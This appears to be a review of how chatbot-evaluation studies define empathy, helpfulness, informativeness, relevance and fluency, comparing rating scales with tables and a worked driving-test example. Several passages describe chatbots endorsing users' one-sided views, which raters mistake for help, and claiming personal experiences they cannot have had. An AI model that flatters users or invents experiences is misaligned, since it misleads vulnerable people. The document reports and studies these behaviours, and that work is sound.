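The team judged **word choice** by how closely a reply's emotional strength matched the message's. It measured the difference using lists of words scored for intensity, pleasantness and energy. Two older systems, MoEL and MIME, often matched the message more closely than newer ones did.

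**Diversity** concerned how often replies were repeated. People gave 5,201 different replies to the 5,255 prompts. EmoCause, the most varied chatbot, gave 4,795, but MoEL gave only 984 and CEM 795.

The last result is the strongest evidence against using a single score, because it is easy to miss in ordinary ratings. In Chen and colleagues' human ratings, MoEL scored higher than MIME on empathy (3.18 to 2.89), although MIME gave 4,719 different replies, nearly five times as many as MoEL. But diversity also depends on how it is measured. Chen and colleagues measured it as the share of different words and word pairs, and on that measure MoEL was more varied.

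These measures show differences between the nine systems that one empathy score couldn't reveal, but they don't show that the four scores add up to empathy. This is because a rare word may be irrelevant, and a calm reply may help someone in a panic more than one that matches their intensity. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues say a human study is needed before anyone uses these measures as a benchmark. All nine systems predate current LLMs, so the figures don't show how repetitive or vague today's chatbots are.

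### A scale for whole conversations

Concannon and Tomalin adapted their Empathy Scale for Human–Computer Communication from a scale for rating human therapists. An observer reads a whole conversation and rates the chatbot on ten items, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extensively").

Nine items come from the Therapist Empathy Scale. They cover concern, expressiveness, acknowledging feelings, warmth, attunement to the user's inner world, understanding the user's way of thinking, understanding their feelings, accepting those feelings, and responsiveness. The adapted versions leave out tone of voice and gestures, which a text chatbot doesn't have. Many items use phrases such as "seems to" so that observers judge only the empathy they perceive.

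The tenth item, fallacy avoidance, is new. Concannon and Tomalin say that a chatbot commits a "credibility fallacy" when it claims an experience it can't have had. For example, it could say of chamomile tea, "Some people say it can help you sleep", but not "It often helps me when I can't sleep". Claiming such an experience may make the user trust the chatbot less and seem to trivialise the user's problem.

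This item conflicts with EPITOME, which counts describing a similar experience as a strong interpretation. One of the examples that earns a 2 is "I also have anxiety attacks at times which makes me really terrified". That sentence may be very comforting from a fellow sufferer, but it is false when a chatbot writes it, so researchers who apply EPITOME to chatbots without changing this rule will give high scores for invented experiences.

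Outside observers were chosen because a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time, so only one user has any given conversation, but any number of observers can read it afterwards. The drawback is that nobody asks the user how empathetic the chatbot seemed. Observer ratings also avoid relying on conversation length, which the makers of the social chatbot XiaoIce used as a sign of empathy. Concannon and Tomalin object that people may play a computer game all day without finding it empathetic.

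In their 2023 paper, Concannon and Tomalin propose the scale but don't test it, and some of the items look hard to tell apart. An observer who gives a 6 for understanding feelings will probably give a similar score for attunement to the user's inner world, since that item also covers feelings. If so, the ten scores might contain only as much information as three or four independent ones. Concannon and Tomalin also don't assume that a 7 on every item is ideal, because people may want something different from a chatbot than from a therapist.

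### Is one score enough?

One argument for a single score is that it costs less to collect. One question takes a few seconds, while EPITOME requires trained raters to go through each reply three times, and the ten-item scale requires someone to read the whole conversation. A single score may also be closer to how users react, since someone deciding whether to open a chatbot again probably has an overall feeling about it rather than separate scores for warmth and understanding.

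Psychotherapy research offers the best evidence for trusting overall impressions of empathy. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 independent samples totalling 6,138 clients. Clients of therapists with higher empathy scores tended to have better outcomes, with a mean correlation of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). An earlier analysis by Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) found a correlation of 0.31 across 59 samples. A correlation of 0.28 corresponds to about 8% of the variation in outcomes, which is modest but not trivial for a single therapist characteristic.

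Impressions of the therapist's empathy, whether from clients, observers or the therapists themselves, predicted outcomes better than tests of empathic accuracy, which check whether a therapist correctly identifies what a client is thinking or feeling. This makes it harder to equate empathy with correct understanding, although Elliott and colleagues themselves describe it simply as understanding what another person is experiencing or trying to express.

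Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, combined 43 samples and found virtually no relation between the effectiveness of therapy and the presence of empathic reflections, which are close to what EPITOME calls interpretations. They conclude that timing, delivery and adjustment to the client are critical. "That sounds humiliating" may help the woman who failed her test if she feels humiliated, but if she says she is mostly angry with the examiner, the supporter needs to notice and change course. A scoring guide that only looks for particular kinds of sentence can't measure whether the supporter does this.

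These findings do not prove that empathy makes therapy work. Clients who are getting better may think more kindly of their therapist, and the results varied considerably between samples. A client's view of a therapist is also very different from a crowd worker's view of one chatbot message. The therapy research supports asking people for an overall impression, but gives much less support to the way most chatbot studies collect one.

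Sharma and colleagues trained a model to apply EPITOME and ran it on 235,000 exchanges from TalkLife. The results are evidence against the single score. Replies with strong expressions of empathy received 45% more likes from seekers than replies without them, except in the case of explorations. Replies with strong explorations received 44% fewer likes than replies with none, but 47% more answers, which makes sense because people tend to answer a question instead of liking it. Two replies with the same EPITOME total may therefore get quite different responses if one contains only a strong emotional reaction and the other only a strong exploration. Using likes as an overall score would discourage developers from having a counselling chatbot ask questions, which would make it worse at counselling. These are correlations, and seekers who got a question may have differed from the others to begin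 with.

Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, tested the value of detailed definitions in another way. They took 18 prediction tasks related to empathy from nine datasets, such as predicting how empathetic a message is or which counselling behaviour it contains. They trained a model on one task, then on a second, and checked whether training on the first had improved its performance on the second.

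Two of the researchers also scored how detailed each task's definition of empathy was and how directly its labels matched that definition. Those scores predicted the benefit better than practical features such as dataset size or text similarity. Tasks whose labels named specific parts of empathy helped more often and did harm less often than tasks with broader labels.

Lahnala and colleagues conclude that researchers need precise definitions with several dimensions. Their experiment shows what models can learn from labels, which differs somewhat from what a reader can learn from a score. But it does show that a detailed definition is not enough if raters must reduce it to one number. In one dataset of condolence messages, annotators considered all six dimensions of the definition at once and gave a single rating. Lahnala and colleagues also put EPITOME among the broader tasks, despite its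 three parts, because outsiders judge each part only as absent, weak or strong.

A single empathy score is reasonable when the question is which of two chatbots people find more empathetic overall, especially if the people who used the chatbots give the score. It is poorly suited to finding out why one did better or what to change. A study could also ask for an overall impression first, then for ratings of a few parts of empathy, and check which parts account for the overall impression.

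### Human and AI replies side by side

In the older studies above, people rated human and chatbot replies on the same scale, so the two can be compared within each study.

| Study | Raters | Human replies | Best chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | 221 crowd workers | 4.19 | 4.08 |
| Chen and colleagues | Five volunteers | 4.04 | 3.48 |
| Wang and colleagues | One evaluator | 4.05 | 3.96 |

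People scored highest in all three rows, but two of their leads are only about a tenth of a point, which is about one standard error in Rashkin and colleagues' study. In the third row, the best chatbot was Blender, a general-purpose system. Emily, which was trained to bring out positive emotions, scored 3.93. Its training gave it no visible advantage, even though the definition of empathy in that row was written around the same goal.

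In MentalBench, Badawi and colleagues compare human replies with those of more recent AI systems. Three experts with psychiatric training rated replies to 1,000 messages without knowing which replies a person had written. In the conversation printed in full, the human reply got a 3 for empathy and the nine AI replies got between 3 and 5. Badawi and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Ovsyannikova and colleagues as evidence that AI replies can match or beat human ones on empathy.

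The MentalBench comparison is somewhat unfair to the human counsellors. The LLMs were instructed to be supportive and emotionally attuned, but the counsellors may not have had that goal for a written reply. Some of the human replies also come from a dataset whose makers used ChatGPT to standardise the wording of real counselling sessions, so they aren't purely human.

The definition may also favour the LLMs, because warmth and validation are easy to express with a stock phrase. In another MentalBench example, a 19-year-old describes mood swings and outbursts of anger. Seven of the nine LLMs begin by praising her courage or welcoming her decision to reach out, while the human reply thanks her for sharing and turns to her symptoms. The praise should raise a rating based on warmth, but it might lower a rating on the specificity measure of Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, because the same words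 would fit almost any message.

Other recent papers also separate warmth from understanding. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) uses the same seven labels as MentalBench, including separate scores for empathy and understanding. *MentalChat16K* (2025) scores "Empathy & Validation" as one quality and "Active Listening" as another. Using an LLM judge doesn't remove the problem of definition. LLM empathy scores correlated with human ones at 0.36 to 0.43 in *MentalChat16K*, but at close to zero in *StoryMI* (2026), a study of simulated therapy conversations.

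## Helpfulness and informativeness

Some studies define helpfulness as making a distressed person feel better, others as telling them what to do next, and some combine the two. Definitions of informativeness vary even more. A high score can mean that the seeker described the problem fully, that the supporter drew out the description, that the reply was detailed, that its suggestions were useful, or that the chatbot used what it remembered about the user.

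### Whose words are informative?

In *AUGESC*, Zheng, Sabour and colleagues (2022) used informativeness to rate the person seeking support. They had a language model, GPT-J, write about 65,000 support dialogues as extra training data for chatbots. Because the model wrote both sides of each conversation, raters had to check the seeker's messages as well as the supporter's.

Sixty college students rated 60 dialogues from each of five sources, including the original ESConv collection, with three students scoring each dialogue. Each quality had four answer options, scored from 0 to 3. For informativeness, the options ranged from no description of the seeker's emotional problem to a detailed one. According to the guideline, "I am sad" gives little information, whereas a seeker who says they feel lonely because their best friend, their dog, has died describes both a feeling and a situation.

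A dialogue can score high on informativeness of this kind even when the support is poor. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-3, an early LLM, write dialogues without training it on ESConv. In one, the supporter tells a student who has failed a project that "Talking to me is like talking to a wall". The GPT-3 dialogues averaged 2.23 for informativeness, not far below the trained model's 2.41. The gap was much wider for helpfulness, which concerns the supporter (1.62 versus 2.12).

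Zhang and colleagues reused the label "informativeness" for FEEL but applied it to the supporter, defining it as how far the supporter guides the seeker to describe the problem in detail. The change makes sense because FEEL compares chatbots, and it would be unfair to mark a chatbot down for having a quiet user.

The two definitions will often lead to similar scores, since good questions tend to produce full answers. The scores differ when a seeker explains everything in the first message. Zheng and colleagues' raters would give that dialogue a 3, but Zhang and colleagues' raters would have no reason to, because the supporter did nothing to prompt the explanation.

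Six computer science students applied the FEEL definitions to 200 dialogues from ESConv and AugESC. If one student's score was more than a point away from the others', that student scored the dialogue again. When the disagreement was more general, all six re-evaluated the dialogue together. They could see each other's scores while doing so, so the final averages partly reflect discussion.

The LLM judge doesn't seem to fully apply the new definition. Zhang and colleagues had LLMs write their own scoring steps. The sample steps for informativeness begin with reading the seeker's description, extracting the emotional problems and checking whether the description includes specific causes. An LLM that follows those steps is again scoring the seeker's description, as in AugESC. FEEL's informativeness scores still correlated with the students' scores at 0.40. The students may have done much the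 same thing, or full descriptions and good guidance may usually occur together.

Other researchers use informativeness to describe the content of the supporter's replies. Zhou and colleagues' 2023 study, which used ESConv, defines an informative reply as varied and detailed, so a long, varied reply could score well even if its advice was poor. In MentalBench, Badawi and colleagues define informativeness as how useful and relevant the suggestions are to the user's concern, so poor advice should score low however detailed it is. Their scoring guide makes this slightly less clear, because it reserves a score of 5 for "relevant, rich detail".

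*ENPMR-Bench* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots that keep a record of a user's past conversations recall the right thing at the right time, such as a close friendship when the user feels lonely. Its scoring prompt defines informativeness as how well a reply uses personal memories to give relevant, targeted support. An appendix calls the same measure "Information" and describes it as the relevance and adequacy of the chatbot's recommendations.

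In one of their examples of the difference, a student is exhausted after skipping lunch. The first reply suggests slowing down, breathing or going for a short walk. For the second, the researchers supplied the right memory, and the reply mentions that the student likes savoury snacks and suggests picking something up from a convenience store. Eating is better advice for someone who skipped lunch, but a chatbot could have suggested it without remembering which snacks the student likes.

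In this study by Fu and colleagues, two people rated replies from four LLMs. When the researchers supplied the right memory instead of letting the LLM choose one, each LLM's average information score rose by 0.49 to 0.72 points on a five-point scale, more than its scores for fluency, human-likeness or empathy. Both definitions predict such a rise, so the result doesn't show which one the raters had in mind.

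Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, used the definition closest to the everyday meaning of helpfulness. They asked raters whether the reply gave clear, useful information that helped to solve their problem or ease their emotions. The raters were 50 undergraduates, who judged replies to their own messages after conversations of at least eight turns with the chatbots.

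| Study | What earns a high informativeness score | Whose words raters judge |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A full description of the emotional problem | The seeker's |
| Zhang and colleagues | Guiding the seeker to describe the problem | The supporter's, and their effect on the seeker |
| Zhou and colleagues | A varied and detailed reply | The supporter's |
| Badawi and colleagues | Useful and relevant suggestions | The supporter's |
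| Fu and colleagues | Good use of memories, or adequate recommendations | The supporter's, with or without the user's history |
| Ye and colleagues | Clear information that solves a problem or eases emotions | The supporter's |

A paper that reports only "informativeness: 2.4" could therefore be describing either person in the conversation.

### Helpfulness as relief, advice or both

When Liu and colleagues collected ESConv, seekers rated helpfulness by saying whether the latest messages had made them feel better. Zheng and colleagues kept that meaning, asking how far the supporter succeeds in reducing the seeker's distress. But their raters were students reading a finished dialogue, who had to infer the seeker's relief from the text. The rating guideline gives examples for every other quality, but for helpfulness it gives only four options, from "Not helpful" to "Completely helpful".

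When one program writes a whole dialogue, it writes both the supporter's messages and the seeker's replies. The program may therefore score well for helpfulness by making its seekers easy to console, without offering better support. The GPT-J dialogues averaged 2.12 for helpfulness, close to the 2.23 for ESConv, in which human seekers wrote their own replies. The GPT-J score may reflect good support, easily consoled seekers, or both.

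*When Seekers Are Hard to Help* compares how well models support cooperative and difficult seekers. An LLM played both kinds of seeker, with the difficult ones resisting support, giving little away or becoming more upset. An LLM judge scored the conversations. GPT-5.4 had the best overall results with difficult seekers, but its mood improvement score was still 69% lower than with cooperative ones.

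Badawi and colleagues also define helpfulness as relief. They sort MentalBench's seven qualities into a cognitive group and an affective (emotional) group, and put helpfulness in the affective group.

| Group | Label | What raters judge | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Guidance | Structure, next steps and recommendations the user can act on | Specific steps or clear advice |
| Cognitive | Informativeness | How useful and relevant the suggestions are | Rich, relevant detail |
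| Cognitive | Relevance | Staying on topic and fitting the context | A highly focused reply |
| Cognitive | Safety | Following mental health guidelines and avoiding harmful suggestions | A fully safe reply that meets professional standards |
| Affective | Empathy | Warmth, validation and concern | Deep empathy that fully acknowledges and validates |
| Affective | Helpfulness | Reducing distress and improving the user's emotional state | Strong reassurance that clearly calms or supports |
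| Affective | Understanding | Reflecting the user's emotional experience and mental state accurately | A clear grasp of the user's situation |

Under this guide, a reply that explains how to rebook a driving test could get a 5 for guidance and a 2 for helpfulness, because the guide defines a 2 as slight or indirect help without clear emotional support.

The three experts who rated the replies may not have separated relief from advice so sharply. In the conversation that Badawi and colleagues print with its ratings, the six AI replies that tied with the human reply on empathy got a 4 or 5 for helpfulness, while the human reply got a 2. The human reply also got a 1 for guidance and a 2 for informativeness, so its lack of advice seems to have lowered its score for relief.

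Scores averaged over 1,000 conversations also support this. Across the nine LLMs, average helpfulness correlates at 0.98 with both guidance and informativeness, but at 0.87 with empathy. Nine LLMs is a small sample, and a strong LLM tends to score well on every quality. Still, these correlations give little reason to read MentalBench's helpfulness as purely emotional, whichever group it is placed in.

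Zhang and colleagues define helpfulness as the supporter's capacity both to relieve distress and to give constructive advice. A rater then has to decide how to score a supporter who does only one of these, and two careful raters could easily disagree.

Ye and colleagues' written criteria define helpfulness as meeting the user's needs with "practical and actionable support". The question their students saw also allowed for emotional support, so a student who felt comforted but got no advice could honestly answer with a 5. A reader who knew only the written criteria would mistake that 5 for a high rating of the advice.

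Their LLM judge used yet another guide, which reserves a 4 for concrete solutions that come with emotional validation and limits overly long replies to a 2. For overall quality, a reply can score no higher than 2 if it is longer than 40 words or lists suggestions. A good three-step plan could therefore score well on helpfulness but poorly overall.

The same researchers later separated relief from advice in *EmoHarbor*, whose scales *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* reproduces. These scales define helpfulness as the extent to which the supporter addresses the user's problem or request with useful content that the user can act on. Clear and concrete suggestions earn a 4, while replies of more lasting use, such as one that gives the user a way of thinking through similar problems, earn a 5. Mood improvement has its own score. The main text of the 2026 study also calls the helpfulness measure "Problem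 Resolution", which is arguably the better name.

The split proved useful when eight experienced counsellors tried the scales. They played difficult clients, and each of eight chatbots received ratings from three of them. Five chatbots tied at 3.00 for helpfulness, but their scores for mood improvement ranged from 2.33 for MindChat, a specialised support chatbot, to 3.67 for Doubao, a general-purpose one. Helpfulness scores alone would not have distinguished these five. With three ratings per chatbot, however, one strict counsellor can change an average considerably, so the order may not be reliable.

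### Suggestion, comforting, guidance and supportiveness

Many studies rate relief or advice without using the word "helpfulness". The table sorts the labels by what raters judge. It also covers two senses of informativeness that other studies call by different names.

| What raters judge | Labels for it |
|---|---|
| Relief from distress | Helpfulness (AugESC, MentalBench), comforting (ESConv), supportiveness (Zhou and colleagues), mood improvement (*EmoHarbor*) |
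| Practical advice | Helpfulness (*EmoHarbor*), suggestion (ESConv), guidance and informativeness (MentalBench) |
| Drawing out the problem | Informativeness (FEEL), identification (ESConv), explorations (EPITOME) |
| Use of what the chatbot knows about the user | Informativeness (ENPMR-Bench), personalisation (*EmoHarbor*) |

The ESConv comparison questions use the word "helpful" for identification (exploring) and suggestion (advising) but not for comforting, whereas the seekers' ratings from the same study used it for relief.

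Labels in the same row don't measure exactly the same thing. ESConv's suggestion question is about whether the advice helps with the person's problems, while MentalBench's guidance score depends on whether the advice is specific and easy to act on. A MentalBench rater could give "Hand in your notice tonight" a high score for guidance because it is very specific, and mark it down for informativeness and safety. An ESConv rater has only the one question for judging the advice and would presumably prefer the other chatbot.

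Comforting and supportiveness also differ slightly. ESConv raters judge how skilfully a chatbot comforts the seeker. They can judge this even if the seeker stays upset. Zhou and colleagues define supportiveness by a shift towards more positive emotions, so a skilful reply that doesn't improve the seeker's emotions shouldn't count as supportive.

The harm a vague label does depends on the chatbots being rated. Zheng and colleagues asked each of their 60 students to discuss one personal problem with two versions of the same chatbot, only one of which had been trained on AugESC. They then asked the students the ESConv questions.

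| Question | AugESC version won | Other version won |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 68% | 22% |
| Comforting | 55% | 22% |
| Suggestion | 58% | 15% |
| Overall preference | 58% | 28% |

The AugESC version was rated higher on every quality, so it would probably also have won on a single question about helpfulness, whether "helpful" meant comforting or giving good advice. But when one chatbot is better at comforting and the other at advice, which one is rated more helpful depends on how the question is worded.

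### One conversation under every definition

Suppose the woman who failed her driving test begins by writing only "I failed my driving test again." The chatbot replies, "I'm sorry. What's bothering you most about it?" She writes, "Everyone at work knew I was taking it, and I keep picturing their faces tomorrow. My manager only gave me the new role because I said I'd be driving by June." The chatbot answers, "Check for cancelled slots tonight, because they go quickly. Then ask your instructor to spend two lessons on whatever you failed." She ends the conversation with "OK, I'll check tonight. I still feel sick about tomorrow."

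The chatbot also has a record, from a conversation last month, that she trusts a colleague called Priya. It makes no use of this.

The scores below are what a careful rater might give. Raters in Badawi et al. and Fu et al. judged single replies, so those rows cover only the chatbot's advice. The other rows cover the whole conversation. The row for Zhou et al. has a word instead of a number.

| Label and study | Score | Reason |
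|---|---|---|
| Informativeness, Zheng and colleagues | 3 (of 0–3) | Her second message gives the people involved, the consequences and what she dreads |
| Informativeness, Zhang and colleagues | 2 (of 0–3) | One open question brought out the details, but the chatbot asked nothing more |
| Informativeness, Zhou and colleagues | Middling | The advice has some detail, but both replies are short |
| Informativeness, Badawi and colleagues | 3 (of 1–5) | The suggestions are useful for the next test, but not for tomorrow |
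| Informativeness, Fu and colleagues, scoring prompt | 1 (of 1–5) | The chatbot uses nothing it remembers about her |
| Information, Fu and colleagues, appendix | 3 (of 1–5) | The recommendations are relevant but leave out her main worry |
| Informativeness, Ye and colleagues | 4 (of 1–5) | She learns that cancelled slots go quickly and plans to look for one |
| Helpfulness, Zheng and colleagues | 0 (of 0–3) | She still feels sick at the end |
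| Helpfulness, Badawi and colleagues | 2 (of 1–5) | The advice may help indirectly, but it contains no reassurance |
| Helpfulness, Zhang and colleagues | 1 or 2 (of 0–3) | The advice is constructive, but it brings no relief |
| Helpfulness, Ye and colleagues | 4 (of 1–5) | The support is practical, and she intends to act on it |
| Helpfulness, *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* | 4 (of 1–5) | Both suggestions are clear and concrete |
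| Guidance, Badawi and colleagues | 5 (of 1–5) | The reply sets out two specific steps |
| Mood improvement, *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* | 2 (of 1–5) | Her distress hasn't eased |

Although no rater has made a mistake, the conversation gets both the highest and the lowest possible scores for informativeness, and its helpfulness scores range from the lowest possible to one point below the highest.

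In a different ending, the chatbot answers her second message with "No wonder you're dreading it. Failing when everyone knows about it is horrible, and it doesn't make you any worse at your job." She replies, "Thank you. I feel a bit calmer." Zheng and colleagues' raters might now give a 2 for helpfulness, and Badawi and colleagues' raters a 4 or 5. The guidance score drops to 1, and the helpfulness score in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* falls to about 2 because she has nothing to act on.

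The reply's score on Ye and colleagues' measure would depend on which wording the rater followed. It scores poorly by the written criteria because it offers no practical support, but it could score well on the students' question. Informativeness, as Zheng and colleagues define it, stays at 3 because the woman's description of her problem has not changed.

### Agreement that feels like help

Even with a precise definition of helpfulness, raters may still miss something that matters in a reply. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters notice when a chatbot agrees with the user's version of events, a behaviour that is easy to mistake for comfort.

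Chi and colleagues distinguish three things a supportive reply can do. Suppose the woman says that her examiner failed her out of spite. "No wonder you're upset" soothes her. "Could the marking sheet show what he saw?" reframes the event, offering another way to look at it. "He obviously had it in for you" endorses her view, although the chatbot cannot check whether it is true. They worry that endorsement may strengthen the interpretation that is causing the distress.

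The study used 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges checked 8,930 replies for nine behaviours, such as validating feelings or agreeing with the user's moral judgement of someone else. A statistical analysis grouped the behaviours into soothing, reframing and endorsing. The table shows how the friend and therapist replies differed from the default ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much replies typically vary.

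| Behaviour | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

The friend and therapist roles both made the replies more soothing. Compared with the default, the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist endorsed less and reframed more. The extra endorsement was mostly calm agreement with the user's explanations and moral judgements. Replies that heightened the emotion were less common and did not differ reliably between roles.

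Next, 94 US adults recruited online rated 90 of the replies. Each person read one post and its three replies in random order, without knowing which role had produced which reply or that an LLM had written them. They scored helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the averages were 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Neither helpfulness nor desirability ratings differed significantly between roles.

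The lay participants also checked each reply for the nine behaviours. For 60 of the replies, Chi and colleagues compared the participants' answers with those of two clinically trained annotators. The annotators agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority vote of the participants caught 18 of them (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). When both annotators agreed that a form of endorsement was absent, the majority vote also marked it absent 86% of the time. The participants were therefore more likely to miss endorsement than to mark it where it was absent. They caught 86% of the soothing that both annotators had marked.

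Unlike chatbot users, these participants were instructed to look for endorsement. People who give a quick helpfulness score are probably even less likely to notice when a reply takes their side without good reason. The participants did notice style, since they guessed the role correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

The two annotators agreed only modestly about endorsement (kappa 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their annotations are a shaky reference for the 60% figure. The helpfulness comparison is also less decisive than it looks, because the statistical test counted the friend and therapist as equivalent if their ratings were within half a point of each other, a generous margin on a scale from 0 to 4. The two roles differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation, so even raters who disliked endorsement might have produced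 averages this close.

Chi and colleagues didn't measure harm either, and endorsement is sometimes right, since some examiners really are unfair. A person whose own anger the chatbot has just confirmed might rate the reply higher than an outsider would, and might find the endorsement harder to spot. This study can't show either effect, because its participants were judging replies to strangers.

The results suggest that a helpfulness rating from users is best read as a report of how the reply came across. Users are the best source on whether a reply brought relief, but their ratings are weak evidence that it was accurate, balanced or good for them in the longer run. This problem probably affects definitions based on relief the most. The reply "He obviously had it in for you" may calm the woman tonight, and a MentalBench rater who saw that effect could properly give it a 5 for helpfulness.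 A definition based on useful content would at least prompt the rater to ask what she can do with the reply.

Counsellors interviewed for *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* similarly complained that chatbots took the client's side so firmly that they could reinforce one-sided views. In response, the researchers kept their definition of helpfulness and added a separate score, balanced emotional support, for accepting the client's emotions without blind agreement.

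## Relevance, coherence, fluency and naturalness

Most studies also check whether a reply fits the conversation, usually called relevance or coherence, and whether it is well written, usually called fluency or naturalness. These four labels overlap so much that some papers define one in terms of another. In several older studies, the best chatbots and human writers had similar fluency scores, but their relevance scores still differed clearly.

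### Relevance

The EmpatheticDialogues relevance question covered both whether a reply was on-topic and whether it seemed appropriate to the conversation. *CARE* (2022), on a chatbot that reasons about causes, keeps both criteria. In *CheerBots* (2021), raters judged only whether a reply was related to the conversation and its topic.

Appropriateness can then be rated under another label. *An Iterative Associative Memory Model for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) limits relevance to the topic and content of the dialogue, and defines empathy as whether the emotion in a reply is appropriate. Rashkin and colleagues' raters could give a low relevance rating to the cruel reply to the woman who failed her driving test, "I'm so sorry. You must be failing at work too." Under the 2024 definitions, the cruelty would lower the reply's empathy rating, but the reply would still seem relevant.

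Studies also differ in how much of the conversation a reply must be relevant to. In *Empathetic BERT2BERT Conversational Model* (2021), which tested chatbots in Arabic, raters judged whether a reply was relevant to the message it answered. In most of the other studies, raters judged relevance to the whole dialogue so far. If the woman adds in a second message that her phone is about to die, "Better find a charger" is relevant to that message but not to anything she is upset about.

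Two other meanings of relevance have little to do with topic. In *MindTailor*, relevance meant how well a reply fitted the participant's own situation, which only the participant can judge. Sesagiri Raamkumar and Loh suggest asking whether a conversation is relevant to a particular type of emotion, such as embarrassment. A conversation could be rated relevant in this sense even if the supporter handled the embarrassment badly.

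When Chen and colleagues tested EmpHi, volunteers rated whether each reply was relevant to the context. The team also used BLEU as an automatic measure of relevance, although BLEU only counts shared words.

| Chatbot | Relevance, human ratings (1–5) | Relevance, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| EmpHi | 3.66 | 0.382 |
| MoEL | 3.18 | 0.330 |
| MIME | 2.90 | 0.324 |
| Multitask Transformer | 2.58 | 0.353 |

EmpHi comes first in both the automatic results and the human ratings, but the Multitask Transformer comes second on BLEU and last in the human ratings. Chen and colleagues nonetheless describe the automatic results as consistent with the human ones. Four chatbots are too few for a firm conclusion about BLEU, but the table is a good reason to check how a paper measured relevance before using its figures.

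### Coherence

Zheng and colleagues' AugESC guideline defines a coherent dialogue as one that stays on-topic, goes into depth and moves naturally between topics. *CheerBots* calls staying on-topic "relevance", but the AugESC guideline requires more than a shared subject. In one of its examples of incoherence, someone talks about how much they love their dog and gets the answer that dogs have a good sense of smell. Both sentences are about dogs, so a rater who checked only the topic could give the answer a high score for relevance. As a reply to the woman, "Most driving tests take about forty minutes" would fail in the same way.

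AugESC rates contradictions separately, under consistency. Zheng and colleagues found one generated dialogue in which a seeker mourns a dog they had raised for 14 years, then gives its age as 13. Consistency also covers roles, so a dialogue scores lower if the supporter starts describing personal problems and the seeker comforts them.

*Is ChatGPT Equipped with Emotional Dialogue Capabilities?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies the term "coherence" to single replies, defining it as the coherence and relevance of a reply to the dialogue history. This definition is partly circular, and the rest of it describes relevance.

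Treating the different meanings as different qualities can reduce the confusion. *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) does this for an LLM judge that scores several kinds of text. It defines coherence in dialogue as how well a reply follows from the conversation so far, and coherence in summaries as how well the parts fit together.

A long counselling dialogue needs both kinds of coherence. A chatbot might advise the woman to tell one friendly colleague in the morning and, four messages later, to keep the result to herself. A rater who saw either message alone could reasonably give it a 5 for relevance, because each is sensible and on-topic. Only a rater who reads both will notice that they conflict. Studies differ on whether that rater should lower the score for coherence or for consistency.

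### Fluency

Definitions of fluency vary at least as much. The table covers ten studies of chatbots for empathy or emotional support, including *E-CORE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which is by a different team from ENPMR-Bench.

| Study | Easy to understand | Correct or accurate language | Natural or human-like | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | Yes | | |
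| ESConv, 2021 | Yes | | | "Fluent" |
| *CheerBots*, 2021 | | Yes | | |
| *Empathetic BERT2BERT Conversational Model*, 2021 | Yes | | | |
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Yes | | |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Yes | | |
| *CARE*, 2022 | | Yes | | "Fluent" |
| Fu and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Fluent" |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | | | | Coherence and smoothness |
| *An Iterative Associative Memory Model for Empathetic Response Generation*, 2024 | | | Yes | "Fluent" |

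Six of the ten definitions of fluency mention being easy to understand and six mention correct or accurate language, but only four mention both. Four of the ten use the word "fluent" to explain fluency, so raters have to supply their own meaning.

These differences matter most for informal replies. If a chatbot answered the woman with "ugh not again!! ppl at work wont even care tho", the reply could get a 5 under the Arabic study's definition, because most people would understand it. A *CheerBots* rater, who judged only grammar, might give it a 2.

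Zhao and colleagues' definition of fluency, which covers coherence as well as smoothness, differs most from the others. An annotator acted as the seeker in 89 dialogues and compared ChatGPT with MISC, an older chatbot trained on ESConv. ChatGPT won on fluency 61 times and lost six times. It may have won by writing better sentences, by sticking to the point, or both. The paper defines coherence partly as relevance in its other test, so readers could easily take "fluency" to mean something much narrower than it does.

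Fu and colleagues gave their annotators more help, with an anchored scale for each quality:

| Score | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Human-like, grammatical, fluent and very easy to understand | Perfectly related to the dialogue |
| 4 | For raters who hesitate between 3 and 5 | For raters who hesitate between 3 and 5 |
| 3 | A few grammar errors that don't hinder understanding | Related to some extent |
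| 2 | For raters who hesitate between 1 and 3 | For raters who hesitate between 1 and 3 |
| 1 | Many grammar errors, and difficult to understand | Completely unrelated to the dialogue |

This guide works well for some replies. A reply that has two small errors but is easy to understand gets a 3, whatever the rater thinks of such errors. The guide works less well for a reply such as "It is regrettable that you did not pass the examination on this occasion." The grammar is correct and the meaning is clear, but the sentence isn't very human-like, so it doesn't qualify for a 5. It also has none of the errors that define a 3. A careful rater would probably choose 4, which the guide doesn't describe.

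The guide introduces the relevance scale as a measure of informativeness and relevance, but the scale's levels describe only how closely a reply relates to the dialogue. A short reply that is perfectly on-topic but contains no information should apparently get a 5.

### Naturalness and human-likeness

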